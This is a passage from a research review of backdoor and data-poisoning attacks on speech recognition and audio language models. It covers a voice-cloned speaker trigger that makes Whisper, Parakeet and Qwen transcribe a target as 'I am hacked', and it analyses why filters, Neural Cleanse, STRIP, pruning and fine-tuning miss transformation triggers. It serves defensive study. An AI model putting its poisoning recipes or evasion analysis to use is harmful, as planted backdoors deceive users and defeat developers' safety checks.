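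In phase 2, the attacker trains the model to transcribe anything the target says as "I am hacked". The attacker gives this label to two minutes of the target's real speech and to 18 minutes of audiobook sentences that a voice-cloning program reads in an imitation of the target's voice. The attacker mixes these clips with 3,920 correctly transcribed recordings of other people, so that the model keeps transcribing everyone else correctly, and trains for another 6,000 steps.

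The attacker repeats the target's clips 12 times. If the clips average eight seconds, that makes about 1,800 poisoned examples, or nearly a third of the fine-tuning mix. This is a far larger share than in most data-poisoning attacks, and only someone who runs the fine-tuning or supplies all its data could reach it.

### Results for five voices

Krčo and colleagues took their targets from VoxCeleb2, a large collection of celebrity speech. *Why Did the x-Vector System Miss a Target Speaker?* (2020) describes such recordings as mostly interviews from studios, theatres and red carpets, with varied equipment and background noise. Krčo and colleagues reserved whole recording sessions for testing. Otherwise, the model could have learned the sound of one studio and still appeared to recognise the person. The test clips were all real recordings, so traces of the voice-cloning program cannot explain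 the successes either.

The table shows how often each model replaced the target's words with the attacker's phrase. Whisper comes in several sizes, and Parakeet is a transcription model from NVIDIA. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Target | Whisper-small | Whisper-medium | Whisper-large | Parakeet | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
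| Judi Dench | not given | 90.2% ± 14.3 | 99.5% | 97.0% ± 1.3 | 92.4% ± 5.4 |
| Dev Patel | 66.1% | 49.9% ± 25.1 | 96.0% | 80.8% | 8.5% |
| Michael Sheen | 15.9% | 67.7% ± 6.6 | 91.7% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Naomi Watts | 6.0% | 53.2% ± 11.5 | 70.7% | 74.1% | 43.1% |
| Ryan Gosling | 15.5% | 61.5% ± 17.6 | 88.7% | 54.6% | 26.8% |

The abstract gives only the Dench figures, which are unusually good. The other four targets averaged 61.9% on Parakeet and 20.5% on Qwen2.5-Omni 7B. Larger versions of Whisper were much easier to backdoor, with averages of 25.9% for small and 86.8% for large.

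Dench may have a distinctive voice, or the cloning program may have imitated her better than the others. She was also the primary target because VoxCeleb2 contains so much of her speech, from 59 sessions, which may have given the attack more varied training clips. Distinctiveness can't fully explain the differences between targets, because their order of difficulty changes from model to model. Patel was the easiest of the other four on the small and large versions of Whisper and the hardest on the medium one.

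Results also varied between runs. The average over three runs was 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Since no result can exceed 100%, two runs must have come close to 100% and the third must have reached only about 74%. An attacker who trains once could get either result, but could also test the model before releasing it and retrain if the result is poor.

The cloned speech helped on average. Training on the two real minutes alone, repeated to fill the 20, gave a success rate of 72.6% ± 3.3. The weakest run with cloned speech did about as well, so the whole gain came from the other two runs. Increasing the real speech to six minutes made almost no difference (91.2%). A model trained only on cloned speech would be a more informative comparison. It would show whether this backdoor responds to a real voice because its training included real speech, unlike the backdoor trained entirely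 on converted speech, which did not respond to one.

### False activation on similar voices

On speakers unrelated to the target, the Dench backdoor fired on 1.7% of clips in Whisper-medium and on none in Parakeet. The Whisper figure averages three runs of 80 test clips each. Its standard deviation of 2.9 points implies that the backdoor fired on four clips in one run and on none in the other two.

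Because randomly chosen strangers are an easy test, Krčo and colleagues also tested the Whisper models on the 16 people whose voices were closest to each target's, according to a speaker recognition model, and on groups of the same gender or accent. Each person supplied 20 clips, making 320 per group. With Naomi Watts as the target, the backdoor in Whisper-medium activated on 10.9% of the clips (about 35) from the closest voices, compared with 0.8% for unrelated speakers. Those 35 or so clips came from 10 of the 16 people. The backdoor triggered by Michael Sheen's voice almost never activated for anyone else.

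In other cases a few people accounted for most or all of the false activations. When Whisper-large had Dench as its target, all 22 false activations in the same-accent group came from two people, so the backdoor fired on more than half of their 40 combined clips. The rate for the whole group was only 6.9%, which would be a poor guide to how often the backdoor fires on either person's speech. A test that left them out would have found no false activations in that group.

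Similarity of voice explains only part of this pattern. Among people whose voices scored as close to the target's, some set off the backdoor and others did not. Speaker recognition researchers have long known of such differences. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, gave animal names to speakers who cause unusual numbers of errors. A "wolf" is someone whom a system often accepts as other people. Even systems built to tell speakers apart still struggle with similar voices. *ReDimNet2+* (2026), a paper on speaker verification, lists error rates for one standard model of 1.12% on an ordinary test and 2.12% on a test with more similar speakers. A transcription model with a speaker backdoor is unlikely to do better at this.

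### Qwen and the FLEURS recordings

The two Qwen2.5-Omni audio language models were much less selective than Whisper-medium and Parakeet, which never output the attacker's phrase on FLEURS, a benchmark of read sentences. The 3B Qwen model output it for 26.1% of FLEURS recordings and the 7B model for 19.5%, although their false activation rate on unrelated VoxCeleb2 speakers was only 3.8%. The 3B model's FLEURS rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.4 points.

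These misfires explain nearly all the damage to the Qwen models' transcription. The 7B model's word error rate on FLEURS rose from 9.9% to 26.3%. The backdoor fired in 19.5% of the recordings. If the model got almost every word wrong in those and made its usual errors in the rest, its error rate would be about 27%. The same calculation for the 3B model gives about 30%, close to the measured 30.9%. Whisper-medium's word error rate on FLEURS also nearly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%, but its backdoor never fired on those recordings, so its fine-tuning made it worse at transcribing ordinary speech.

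Krčo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the Qwen results. The models also receive a written prompt, which may dilute the effect of the backdoor, and Phase 2 may overwrite some of what they learned earlier. But dilution should make the backdoor fire less often on the target, and doesn't explain why it fired more often on strangers. The models may instead have misfired on FLEURS because the correctly labelled recordings in Phase 2 came only from VoxCeleb2 and the audiobooks, so they never learned that speech recorded like FLEURS should get a normal transcript. However, the same is true of VoxPopuli, a set of parliamentary speeches, and the 7B model misfired on only 0.2% of those recordings. Something more specific about the FLEURS recordings must have resembled the trigger to these models.

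### Noise, echo and the telephone band

Krčo and colleagues tested the Whisper-medium backdoor on Dench's clips after adding noise, adding mild reverberation, or removing the frequencies a traditional telephone line does not carry. The table's last column is calculated from the average and standard deviation in the same way as the 74% above.

| Condition | Average success rate | Standard deviation | Weakest of three runs |
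|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered clips | 90.2% | 14.3 points | about 74% |
| Noise 10 dB below the speech | 81.4% | 27.7 points | about 49% |
| Reverberation, RT60 of 0.3 seconds | 83.5% | 25.4 points | about 54% |
| Only 300 to 3,400 Hz | 53.2% | 49.0 points | 0% to 2% |

The modest average losses under noise and reverberation come mostly from one model, while the other two stayed above 90% in both conditions. The telephone average of 53.2% is even less typical of any single model, since its standard deviation of 49 points requires one run near zero, one around 60% and one close to 100%.

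Krčo and colleagues conclude that some of the cues the backdoor uses lie outside the telephone band. Work on ordinary speaker recognition suggests that the important ones are above it. Zhou and colleagues found that removing everything below 1,000 Hz only slightly reduced a speaker verification model's performance. In a separate test with 100 English speakers, a classifier identified the right person 92.1% of the time from only the frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, and 89.3% of the time from only those between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz. A telephone filter removes all of the upper range. Zhou and colleagues also found that the resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, are much more useful than pitch for identifying a speaker, so a speaker backdoor probably depends more on formants than on pitch.

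However, one of the three models recognised Dench almost perfectly in telephone speech. The telephone band therefore contains enough information to identify her, and models trained in the same way came to rely on different parts of her voice. The models that failed may also have done so because their fine-tuning data contained no telephone speech. Removing only the low frequencies, then only the high ones, and reporting each model's results separately would show which cues each model relies on.

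All the test clips came from the same kind of material as the training clips. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites studies in which shouting and whispering made speaker verification much less accurate. The backdoor may likewise miss a target who shouts or whispers.

### What Phase 1 changes inside the model

To find out what Phase 1 contributes, Krčo and colleagues trained models on the Phase 2 data alone for all 10,000 steps. These one-phase models succeeded on 84.9% of Dench's speech clips, compared with 83.5% for the two-phase models tested alongside them. (The 90.2% reported elsewhere for two-phase training may come from a different set of test clips.) Planting a fixed phrase therefore doesn't require Phase 1, so an attacker who controlled only the fine-tuning data could do it. But the one-phase models also fired on 2.5% of other people's clips, while the two-phase models fired on none,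 and their word error rate on audiobooks was 5.4%, compared with 4.2% for the two-phase models.

A simple classifier could distinguish Dench from other speakers with about 98% accuracy using the last encoder layer of either kind of model, but the distinction was much more prominent in the two-phase model. Along the direction in which the encoder's vectors varied most from clip to clip, whether the speaker was Dench accounted for 72% of the variation in the two-phase model and less than 1% in the one-phase model. The two-phase model also placed her real and cloned speech in separate groups, which shows that a model can distinguish a good imitation from the original. This may help explain why backdoors trained on converted voices ignore real ones.

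The researchers then took 16 of Dench's clips on which only the two-phase model produced the attacker's phrase. They ran each clip through both models and copied the output of one late encoder layer from the two-phase model into the one-phase model, which then produced the phrase for 12 of the 16. Copying in the opposite direction, from any layer after the first few, stopped the two-phase model from producing it.

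The experiment shows that the late encoder layers carry the signal that activates the backdoor. Krčo and colleagues also claim that the direction representing the target's identity is causally necessary. But they copied whole layers, which also contain the words, the background sound and possibly an early form of the attacker's phrase. Removing only that direction would test the claim.

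## Why defenses built for added sounds miss transformations

Most backdoor defenses depend on an assumption about the trigger. A filter can remove a trigger only if it is separate from the speech, and a program that searches for a hidden pattern can find it only if the same pattern works in every recording. Triggers made by slowing speech or converting the voice meet neither condition. Other defenses look for poisoned clips in the training data or change the model's weights. These defenses don't depend on the trigger being an added sound, so their failures need a different explanation.

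| Defense | What has to be true of the backdoor | Does slowed speech fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, denoising, speech detection | The trigger is separate from the speech | No |
| Neural Cleanse | One small, fixed pattern activates it in any recording | No |
| STRIP | The trigger still works in a mix with other recordings | Possibly not |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Inside the model, poisoned clips differ from clean clips with the same label | Probably |
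| Pruning | It uses neurons that are idle on clean speech | Unknown |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on clean speech overwrites it | Unknown |

The next table gives the measured results. For the triggers from *Hidden in the Noise*, ordinary performance means the share of untriggered harmful questions that the models refused. For the other attacks, it means benign accuracy. The speech detection figures for the *Hidden in the Noise* triggers are averages over three models.

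| Attack | Defense | Success before | Success after | Ordinary performance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBSM, ResNet-18 | Tone left out, to imitate a filter | 95.8% | 65.0% | |
| PBSM and VSVC, ResNet-18 | Fine-tuning | 95.8% and 97.6% | Above 45% for both | |
| PBSM and VSVC, ResNet-18 | Pruning | 95.8% and 97.6% | Falls along with benign accuracy | Falls sharply |
| RSRT | None tested | | | |
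| Speed Master | Several common defenses | Above 98% | Still effective, according to its creators | |
| *Hidden in the Noise*, speed | Speech detection | 100% | 83.3% | 100% |
| *Hidden in the Noise*, emotion | Speech detection | 100% | 76.3% | 97.7% |
| *Hidden in the Noise*, accent | Speech detection | 51.1% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| *Hidden in the Noise*, added noise | Speech detection | 88.7% | 1.3% | 99.8% |
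| *Hidden in the Noise*, speed, Qwen2-Audio | Mixing in clean weights | 100% | 65.0% | 100% |
| GDBACK, ECAPA-TDNN | Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | 99.70% | 98.92% | 13.59% |
| GDBACK, ECAPA-TDNN | Phase jitter | 99.70% | 99.66% | 98.85% |
| GDBACK, ECAPA-TDNN | Random all-pass filter | 99.70% | 99.66% | 98.92% |
| GDBACK | Neural Cleanse | | Not detected (index 1.71, threshold 2) | |
| GDBACK, ECAPA-TDNN | Fine-tuning | 99.70% | Almost unchanged | Unchanged or better |
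| GDBACK, ECAPA-TDNN | Pruning | 99.70% | Falls along with benign accuracy | Falls |

### Removing what isn't speech

A low-pass filter removes sound above a chosen frequency. A filter set to 8 kHz would delete a 21 kHz tone and leave nearly all of the speech. Voice activity detection keeps the parts of a recording that contain speech and discards the rest.

Lin and colleagues used a speech detector called Silero-VAD to cut the pauses from recordings with their triggers. This almost completely disabled the added noise, but the speed and emotion triggers still worked more than three-quarters of the time on average. Cutting pauses doesn't change the speed of the remaining speech. If a question has three seconds of speech and one second of pauses, playing it at 0.8 times the normal speed stretches the speech to 3.75 seconds, and removing the pauses doesn't shorten it.

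On Qwen2-Audio, the success rate fell to 55.0% for speed and 35.0% for emotion, but neither fell below 95% on Qwen2.5-Omni or MiniCPM-O. Qwen2-Audio may have relied partly on the length of the pauses, which changes when people slow down or sound sad.

The noise result may not hold for every noise trigger. Lin and colleagues say the detector removes background noise, but a detector that only cuts stretches without speech leaves the noise under the words. If theirs did only that, the models must have relied on the noise between words, and noise added only during the words might survive the detector.

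A filter could remove PBSM's tone but not its raised pitch. Cai and colleagues only simulated filtering by leaving the tone out, which assumes a filter that changes nothing else. They also say filtering would obviously have little effect on VSVC, because voice conversion changes the whole clip, but they give no measurements. They are probably right if the model learned the timbre, but a low-pass filter could weaken the backdoor considerably if the model learned faint high-frequency traces left by the converter.

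### A filter that broke the speaker model

GDBACK delays sounds near 4,000 Hz, so removing everything above 3,400 Hz should remove most of the trigger. When Xiong and colleagues tried this on ECAPA-TDNN, triggered recordings still got the target label 98.92% of the time, but benign accuracy fell from 98.89% to 13.59%. The high rate for triggered recordings doesn't prove that the backdoor survived, because the model may have started to label most filtered speech as the target, with or without the trigger. The paper does not report how often filtered clean speech got the target label, so readers can't rule this out.

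Benign accuracy limits how much this could explain. If the model identified 13.59% of the filtered clean recordings correctly, it could have wrongly given the target's name to at most the other 86.41%. The trigger must then account for at least 98.92 − 86.41 = 12.5 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for each model and for resampling to 8 kHz, which removes everything above 4,000 Hz.

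| Model and treatment | Benign accuracy | Success rate | Minimum due to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, low-pass | 13.59% | 98.92% | 12.5 points |
| x-vector, low-pass | 13.39% | 96.82% | 10.2 points |
| RawNet3, low-pass | 94.13% | 98.21% | 92.3 points |
| ECAPA-TDNN, resampled | 10.32% | 91.81% | 2.1 points |
| x-vector, resampled | 9.98% | 78.40% | 0 points |
| RawNet3, resampled | 55.60% | 96.72% | 52.3 points |

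With the low-pass filter applied, RawNet3 still identified almost everyone correctly when the trigger was absent, so its backdoor clearly survived the filter. For the other two models, the backdoor could account for nearly all of the attack's success rate or very little of it.

The trigger's design gives a reason to doubt the ECAPA-TDNN figure. GDBACK's filter delays sound below 3,400 Hz by at most 2.0 milliseconds, and delays of that size almost never activated the backdoor in other tests of this model. A low-pass filter that removed everything above 3,400 Hz should therefore have disabled the backdoor. The low-pass filter may have cut off gradually, leaving sounds near 4,000 Hz quieter but still present. Quieter sounds keep their timing in a log mel spectrogram, so the delay would still be there. Alternatively, the model may have labelled muffled speech as the target with or without the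 trigger.

The filter would be a poor defense in either case because it left two of the three models unable to identify most speakers. A developer could restore some accuracy by training on filtered recordings, but the poisoned recordings would go through the same filter, and the model could learn whatever was left of the trigger.

### Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern

Neural Cleanse examines a finished model and needs no triggered recordings. For each label, it searches for a mask m and a pattern d that make the model give that label to almost any input x:

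x′ = (1 − m)x + m·d

Where the mask m is 0, the input stays the same, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. The search favours small masks. Getting the model to classify any word as "yes" normally takes a large mask that overwrites much of the clip. If a short tone activates a backdoor for "yes", a small mask covering the tone is enough.

The defense then looks for a label with an unusually small mask. Suppose five labels need masks of size 40, 42, 45, 47 and 12. The median is 42, and the median distance from it is 3. The anomaly index is a label's distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times that median distance. The last label has an index of 30 / (1.4826 × 3), or about 6.7, and an index above 2 is suspicious.

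No mask and pattern can slow a recording down, because slowing it moves sounds to later times. At 0.8 times the normal speed, an event at 0.2 seconds moves to 0.25 seconds, and one at 0.8 seconds moves to 1.0 second. The equation can't make these shifts, because x′ at each moment depends only on x at that same moment and on the fixed values of m and d.

For example, suppose clips A and B are both silent at 0.25 seconds, but at 0.2 seconds A has a value of 3 and B has a value of −1. Slowing the clips should move these values to 0.25 seconds, but the equation gives m·d for both clips there, so it can't produce both 3 and −1. The same argument applies to GDBACK, which moves part of the sound later in time.

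Huang and colleagues note that methods of this kind rely on a trigger shared by all inputs. However, any small pattern that produces the target label would expose the backdoor, even if it differs from the real trigger. RSRT surrounds each altered word with pure silence. If a model had learned to rely on that silence, a mask covering the two ends of the clip might be enough to reveal the backdoor.

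A backdoor can escape detection even when a single pattern closely matches the trigger. ASMA's slow volume changes add nearly the same values to any two recordings of the same length, but those values cover the whole spectrogram. The mask would have to cover it too, so the target label might not stand out.

In the test by Xiong and colleagues, GDBACK's target label had an index of 1.71, and several labels without a backdoor scored about the same or higher, so lowering the threshold to catch it would have produced false alarms. Even a threshold of 2 is loose for a model with 251 speakers. If mask sizes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, about 11 labels would exceed that threshold by chance, half of them because their masks were unusually small.

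The result fits the explanation that a fixed pattern can't reproduce a transformation, but the experiment didn't include an added sound for comparison. If Neural Cleanse also missed a simple tone in the same speaker model, the large number of labels would be a more likely cause of the failure.

### STRIP mixes in other recordings

STRIP checks each recording sent to a deployed model by mixing it with several clean recordings and measuring how much the model's predictions vary. Ordinary speech is hard to recognise when someone else is talking over it, so the model's confidence drops and its predictions change from mix to mix. If the recording contains a tone trigger, the tone is present in every mix, and the model keeps predicting the target label with high confidence.

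STRIP measures the model's uncertainty as entropy,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability the model gives to one label. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, and with three labels it can reach about 1.58. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, or about 1.49. The table works through an invented example with three mixes.

| Recording | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Mix 3 | Average entropy |
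|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.39 |
| With a tone trigger | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.18 |
| Slowed, as a trigger | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.32 |

With a threshold of 0.5, STRIP would flag the tone but let the slowed recording through. The last row assumes that mixing dilutes the trigger. When slow speech overlaps with normal speech, the recording as a whole is no longer slow. Similarly, a second voice adds ordinary pitch and timbre to raised or converted speech. Mixing makes a tone quieter but doesn't remove it.

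Dilution may not hide every transformation from STRIP. GDBACK still usually worked when Xiong and colleagues mixed in other people's speech, although the model then failed to identify about half of the untriggered recordings. STRIP is designed to detect triggers that keep working while ordinary recognition fails, so it might catch GDBACK. But it would miss GDBACK if the model also labelled most untriggered mixes as the target, because clean recordings would then look just as suspicious. Their defense tests do not include STRIP.

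### Looking for poisoned clips in the training data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both take all the training clips with one label, such as "left", and record the output of a late layer of the trained model for each clip. Activation clustering divides the clips into two groups and checks whether one group looks like a separate, smaller set. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the clips vary most and discards those farthest along it.

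Neither detector requires the trigger to be an added sound. If raised pitch makes a model label a clip of "stop" as "left", the clip's internal features may still differ from those of a real "left", just as they might if the trigger were an added tone. PBSM and VSVC seem to produce this difference. In plots of the internal features of backdoored ResNet-18 models, the triggered clips form one cluster whatever word they contain. Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but they give no reason to expect these detectors to fail. The published tests of PBSM, VSVC, RSRT, GDBACK and the *Hidden in the Noise* triggers include neither detector.

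If the detectors did fail, the make-up of the dataset might be the cause. Clips of "left" may already divide into high and low voices, which could hide a pitch trigger. Poisoned clips may also outnumber clean ones within the target class. With 251 speakers and GDBACK's 5% poisoning rate, for example, they would make up about 93% of the target speaker's recordings, so a method that removes the smaller group as poison would discard the clean clips.

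Counting the recordings would expose that attack, because the target would have about 14 times as many as anyone else. The same applies to the other attacks that Xiong and colleagues re-tested at a 5% poisoning rate. Counting is much less useful for a ten-word keyword spotter with 1% of its data poisoned, because the target word's share of the recordings rises only from 10% to about 11%.

Defenders can also filter recordings by sound quality. In the same re-tests, 99.4% of clean recordings scored above 3 on the UTMOS quality predictor. Discarding recordings that scored 3 or lower would remove all the PBSM recordings, but only 13.7% of Speed Master's, 5.3% of ASMA's and 1.0% of GDBACK's. It would also discard more clean speech in a dataset recorded with poor microphones.

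Huang and colleagues suggest checking pitch and timbre with models built to measure them. A pitch tracker can measure a voice at 154 Hz, but it can't show that the voice was originally at 115 Hz. The defender needs other recordings of the same person to find that out. Yao and colleagues had the original recordings for their speaker verification test, and the system matched nearly all of the RSRT clips to the originals but apparently fewer than 1% of the voice-converted ones.

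A defender could compare a clip with the same speaker's other clips instead of with the original. The first version of Speech Commands has 64,727 clips from 1,881 people, or about 34 each. This comparison could catch an attacker who alters existing clips and leaves them under their speakers' names, but an attacker who contributes new clips as a new speaker would avoid it.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

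Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean speech, in the hope that only the backdoor uses them. Cai and colleagues found that pruning lowered the success rates of PBSM and VSVC by almost as much as it lowered accuracy on clean speech. They suggest that the backdoor and the ordinary task share neurons because these triggers are global and complex.

This is plausible for pitch. A keyword spotter needs neurons that respond to formants to tell vowels apart, and a pitch shift moves the formants. Ordinary speaker identification has a less obvious need for a neuron that responds to a short lag near 4,000 Hz, yet pruning did not remove GDBACK without harming benign accuracy either. Neither group pruned a model with an added-sound backdoor for comparison, so their results can't show that pruning failed because of the transformation.

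Fine-tuning on clean speech has affected backdoors very differently. It almost eliminated the guitar-effect backdoor, and in *You Are the Trigger* it removed the speaker-activated one from Whisper. But PBSM and VSVC still succeeded more than 45% of the time after Cai and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 on 10% of the clean training data. GDBACK lost almost none of its effect when Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned ECAPA-TDNN for 50 epochs on 5% of the clean data.

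Clean recordings don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them never directly corrects the model's wrong output on triggered recordings. The backdoor fades only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights it depends on. In the GDBACK test on VoxCeleb1, benign accuracy rose during fine-tuning, so the weights did change, but the backdoor remained.

Training on clean speech may overwrite a voice trigger more easily than GDBACK's delay. Every correct transcript of someone who sounds a little like the target speaker trains the model against the backdoor, but clean speech is unlikely to contain anything like the delay. Transcription also corrects the model word by word, while speaker identification gives it only one label per recording. These explanations are untested, and the experiments also differed in their models, learning rates and amounts of data.

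Lin and colleagues tried a related repair called Fine-Mixing, which combines the weights of the backdoored model with those of a clean one. On Qwen2-Audio it removed the emotion and noise backdoors completely, but the speed trigger still worked 65.0% of the time. On MiniCPM-O it removed the emotion backdoor, but the speed trigger still worked 94.2% of the time and added noise 92.8%. Emotion and speed are both transformations, and only the emotion backdoor was removed from both models, so these results do not support the idea that transformations are generally harder than added sounds to remove from a model's weights.

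Fine-Mixing badly damaged Qwen2.5-Omni, which afterwards refused at most 22.0% of untriggered harmful questions and produced hallucinations and irrelevant answers. The low attack success rates therefore do not show that Fine-Mixing removed the backdoor.

### Reversing the transformation

A defender who knew the exact transformation could undo it. Speech slowed to 0.8 times its original speed regains its original timing when sped up by a factor of 1.25, and in GDBACK's own tests, inverting the filter stopped the trigger from activating the backdoor. But a defender usually doesn't know which transformation the attacker chose or how strong it is.

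A defender could adapt the Neural Cleanse search to transformations by replacing its mask and pattern with x′ = S(x), where S changes the speed and pitch of recording x. The search would look for the mildest change that makes the model give most recordings the same label. Trying speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.05, and whole-semitone pitch shifts of up to 12 semitones in either direction, takes 21 × 25 = 525 combinations. Testing each on 100 clips takes 52,500 predictions, which is manageable for a keyword spotter. The defender would also need to run the search on a clean model for comparison, because strong pitch shifts cause errors even without a backdoor.

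This approach works only for transformations that a few numbers can describe. A defender can't try every possible voice, and a chain of audio effects can have many settings. The approach could also miss a backdoor that depends on traces left by one particular program if the defender used different software.

GDBACK might be relatively easy to undo because the inverse filter does not have to be exact. The attacker applies the filter ten times. If a defender applied the inverse eight times at the right centre frequency, the effect of two passes would remain, and two passes almost never activated the backdoor. According to the filter equation, if the defender applied the inverse ten times but missed the centre frequency by 125 Hz, the remaining delay would be at most about 3.5 milliseconds, which would rarely be enough to activate the backdoor.

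About 32 inverse filters, spaced 250 Hz apart, would therefore cover frequencies up to 8 kHz for a trigger of this strength. The defender could apply each filter to a suspicious recording and see whether the model's answer suddenly changes. Xiong and colleagues suggest that future defenses could measure how models respond to controlled phase compensation, but did not build one.

### Random changes of speed, pitch and phase

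A defender could randomly make small changes to the speed or pitch of every incoming recording, without having to identify the trigger's transformation. The defender's speed change multiplies the trigger's, as the table shows for a trigger that slows speech to 0.8 times its original speed.

| Defender's speed change | Final speed of triggered speech | Final speed of ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
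| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

Mild speed changes would help only if the backdoor responded to a narrow range of speeds. If it fired on anything slower than about 0.9 times normal speed, the first two changes wouldn't stop it. Speeding the audio up by a factor of 1.25 would work, but the model would then have to understand ordinary speech played 25% too fast. The type of change also matters, because time-stretching can restore the timing of speech that an attacker slowed by resampling but leaves the voice almost four semitones too low.

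The tests of GDBACK show that a defense can use the right operation with random settings and still fail. Random all-pass filtering barely affected the attack's success rate on any of the three models. A stable all-pass filter can delay frequencies but can't advance them, so adding another one doesn't remove the trigger's lag near 4,000 Hz. In most cases, it would leave the trigger unchanged or strengthen it, and stronger versions also activate this backdoor.

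Developers can also randomly alter clips during training. Suppose a ten-word dataset has 23,700 clips, of which the attacker has raised 237 by five semitones and labelled them "left". If the developer raises another 1,185 clean clips by the same amount and keeps their correct labels, 1,422 clips have that shift and about 355 of them are labelled "left". The share of shifted clips labelled "left" drops from 100% to about 25%, so raised pitch is a much weaker sign of that label. The model also learns from the correctly labelled clips to recognise words despite the shift, although these clips give it more natural-sounding examples of the trigger.

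Random changes to pitch or speed would also alter the poisoned clips. A clip that the trigger had raised by five semitones, if then lowered by two, would end up three above its original pitch, so the trigger would become less consistent. The tone in PBSM would remain as a second cue. The tests of PBSM and RSRT include no such random changes, in training or in use.

### Replacing the voice

Voice anonymization changes the voice in a recording while keeping the words. If an attacker uses a voice converter G to give recording x the trigger voice s, the defender can convert the result, G(x, s), to another voice s′, producing G(G(x, s), s′). A perfect converter would remove every trace of s. *You Are the Trigger* reports that anonymization also made a backdoor triggered by a person's natural voice activate less often. Anonymization protects less well when the attacker accounts for it during training.

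Anonymization suits keyword spotting and transcription, where the speaker's identity doesn't matter. Speaker identification systems can't use it, because it removes the information they need. It would probably do little against a speed trigger, since most voice converters keep the original timing.

It could even activate the backdoor by accident if the defender and the attacker used the same converter, since other voices made with VCAttack's converter occasionally triggered its backdoor. The defender could reduce this risk by choosing a different converter, or by checking how often anonymized clean speech gets each label before using the system.

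## Natural variation between speakers

Voices differ in pitch and speed without any processing, and some of these differences are as large as the changes attackers make. A transformation backdoor can therefore miss a triggered recording, because the same transformation gives different results on different voices. It can also activate falsely when someone naturally sounds like a processed recording of somebody else. The attacker loses one attempt to a miss, but a false activation harms someone uninvolved in the attack and may alert the model's owner.

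### How much pitch and speaking rate vary

The table gives measured pitch in hertz, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Speech | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a vowel | 119 to 120 | 206 to 207 |
| Reading aloud | 123 ± 28 | 189 ± 29 |
| Phone interview | 133 ± 42 | 171 ± 36 |
| Typical range in speech | 75 to 150 | 150 to 300 |

The vowel figures come from recordings of 20 men and 20 women in *Standardization of acoustic measures for normal voice patterns* (de Felippe, Grillo and Grechi, 2015). *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* gives the figures for reading and interviews, and *The siren song of vocal fundamental frequency for romantic relationships* gives the typical ranges.

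Children's voices are higher, between about 250 and 350 Hz according to *A Preliminary Longitudinal Study on Infant-Directed Speech (IDS) Components*. Children can also change their pitch. In *Children can control the expression of masculinity and femininity through the voice*, girls spoke about three semitones higher when playing feminine characters than when playing masculine ones.

In the reading data, one standard deviation of pitch is about 2.5 semitones for women and 3.5 for men. PBSM's five-semitone shift is 1.4 to 2 standard deviations, and JingleBack's ten-semitone shift is about 3 to 4. A one-semitone shift is less than half a standard deviation, which helps explain why it worked so poorly as a trigger.

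Researchers usually measure articulation rate, the number of syllables per second with pauses left out.

| Speakers and task | Syllables per second |
|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers, reading | 5.11 ± 0.32 |
| Hebrew speakers, reading | 5.25 ± 0.47 |
| Hebrew speakers, answering questions | 4.21 ± 0.32 |
| Very old adults, telling a story from pictures | 4.8 ± 0.7 (range 3.7 to 6.8) |
| Children and adolescents, reading | 2.17 to 6.25 |
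| Children aged two and a half, repeating sentences | 2.7 (median) |

The Mandarin and Hebrew figures are from *Language-independent talker-specificity in first-language and second-language speech production by bilingual talkers*, and those for very old adults are from *Motor–Speech Performance in Very Old Speakers*. The range for children and adolescents, some of whom don't stutter, is from *Reading Fluency in Children and Adolescents Who Stutter*. In *Speech Development Between 30 and 119 Months in Typical Children II*, Mahr, Soriano and colleagues (2021) measured 570 children and found that the rate rises with age.

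None of these figures are reported separately for men and women, though *Multi-parametric analysis of speech timing in inter-talker identical twin pairs* lists sex, dialect, age, emotional state and speaking style among the influences on speaking rate.

### Raising different voices by ten semitones

Raising a 120 Hz voice by ten semitones brings it to about 214 Hz, a common pitch for women. If the pitch of women's voices is normally distributed, with the average and spread measured in reading aloud, about 23% of women speak within a semitone of 214 Hz.

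The same shift raises a 210 Hz voice to about 374 Hz, more than six standard deviations above the women's average. Adults rarely speak that high in ordinary conversation, but they sometimes do when they are angry or talking to a baby. The mothers in the infant-directed speech study averaged 302 Hz with their babies, with a standard deviation of 81 Hz. *Acoustic analysis of clients' expression of self-compassion, self-criticism, and self-protection* gives a range of about 140 to 400 Hz for angry speech. A smart speaker in a home with a baby could therefore pick up adult voices near 374 Hz every day.

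A deep voice ends up much lower than a high one after the same pitch shift. For *Social evaluative implications of sensory adaptation to human voices*, researchers raised recordings of five men to 175% of their original pitch, slightly less than ten semitones. The raised voices averaged only 162 Hz.

A model can't infer a stranger's original pitch from a single pitch-shifted word. The table shows the share of speakers who would activate the backdoor if the model had learned only to assign the target label to any voice above a certain pitch, again assuming normal distributions based on the reading data.

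| Threshold | Men, raised ten semitones | Women, raised ten semitones | Men, natural | Women, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Hz | 65% | over 99% | 0.3% | 35% |
| 250 Hz | 27% | 96% | 0% | 1.7% |
| 300 Hz | 5% | 77% | 0% | 0% |

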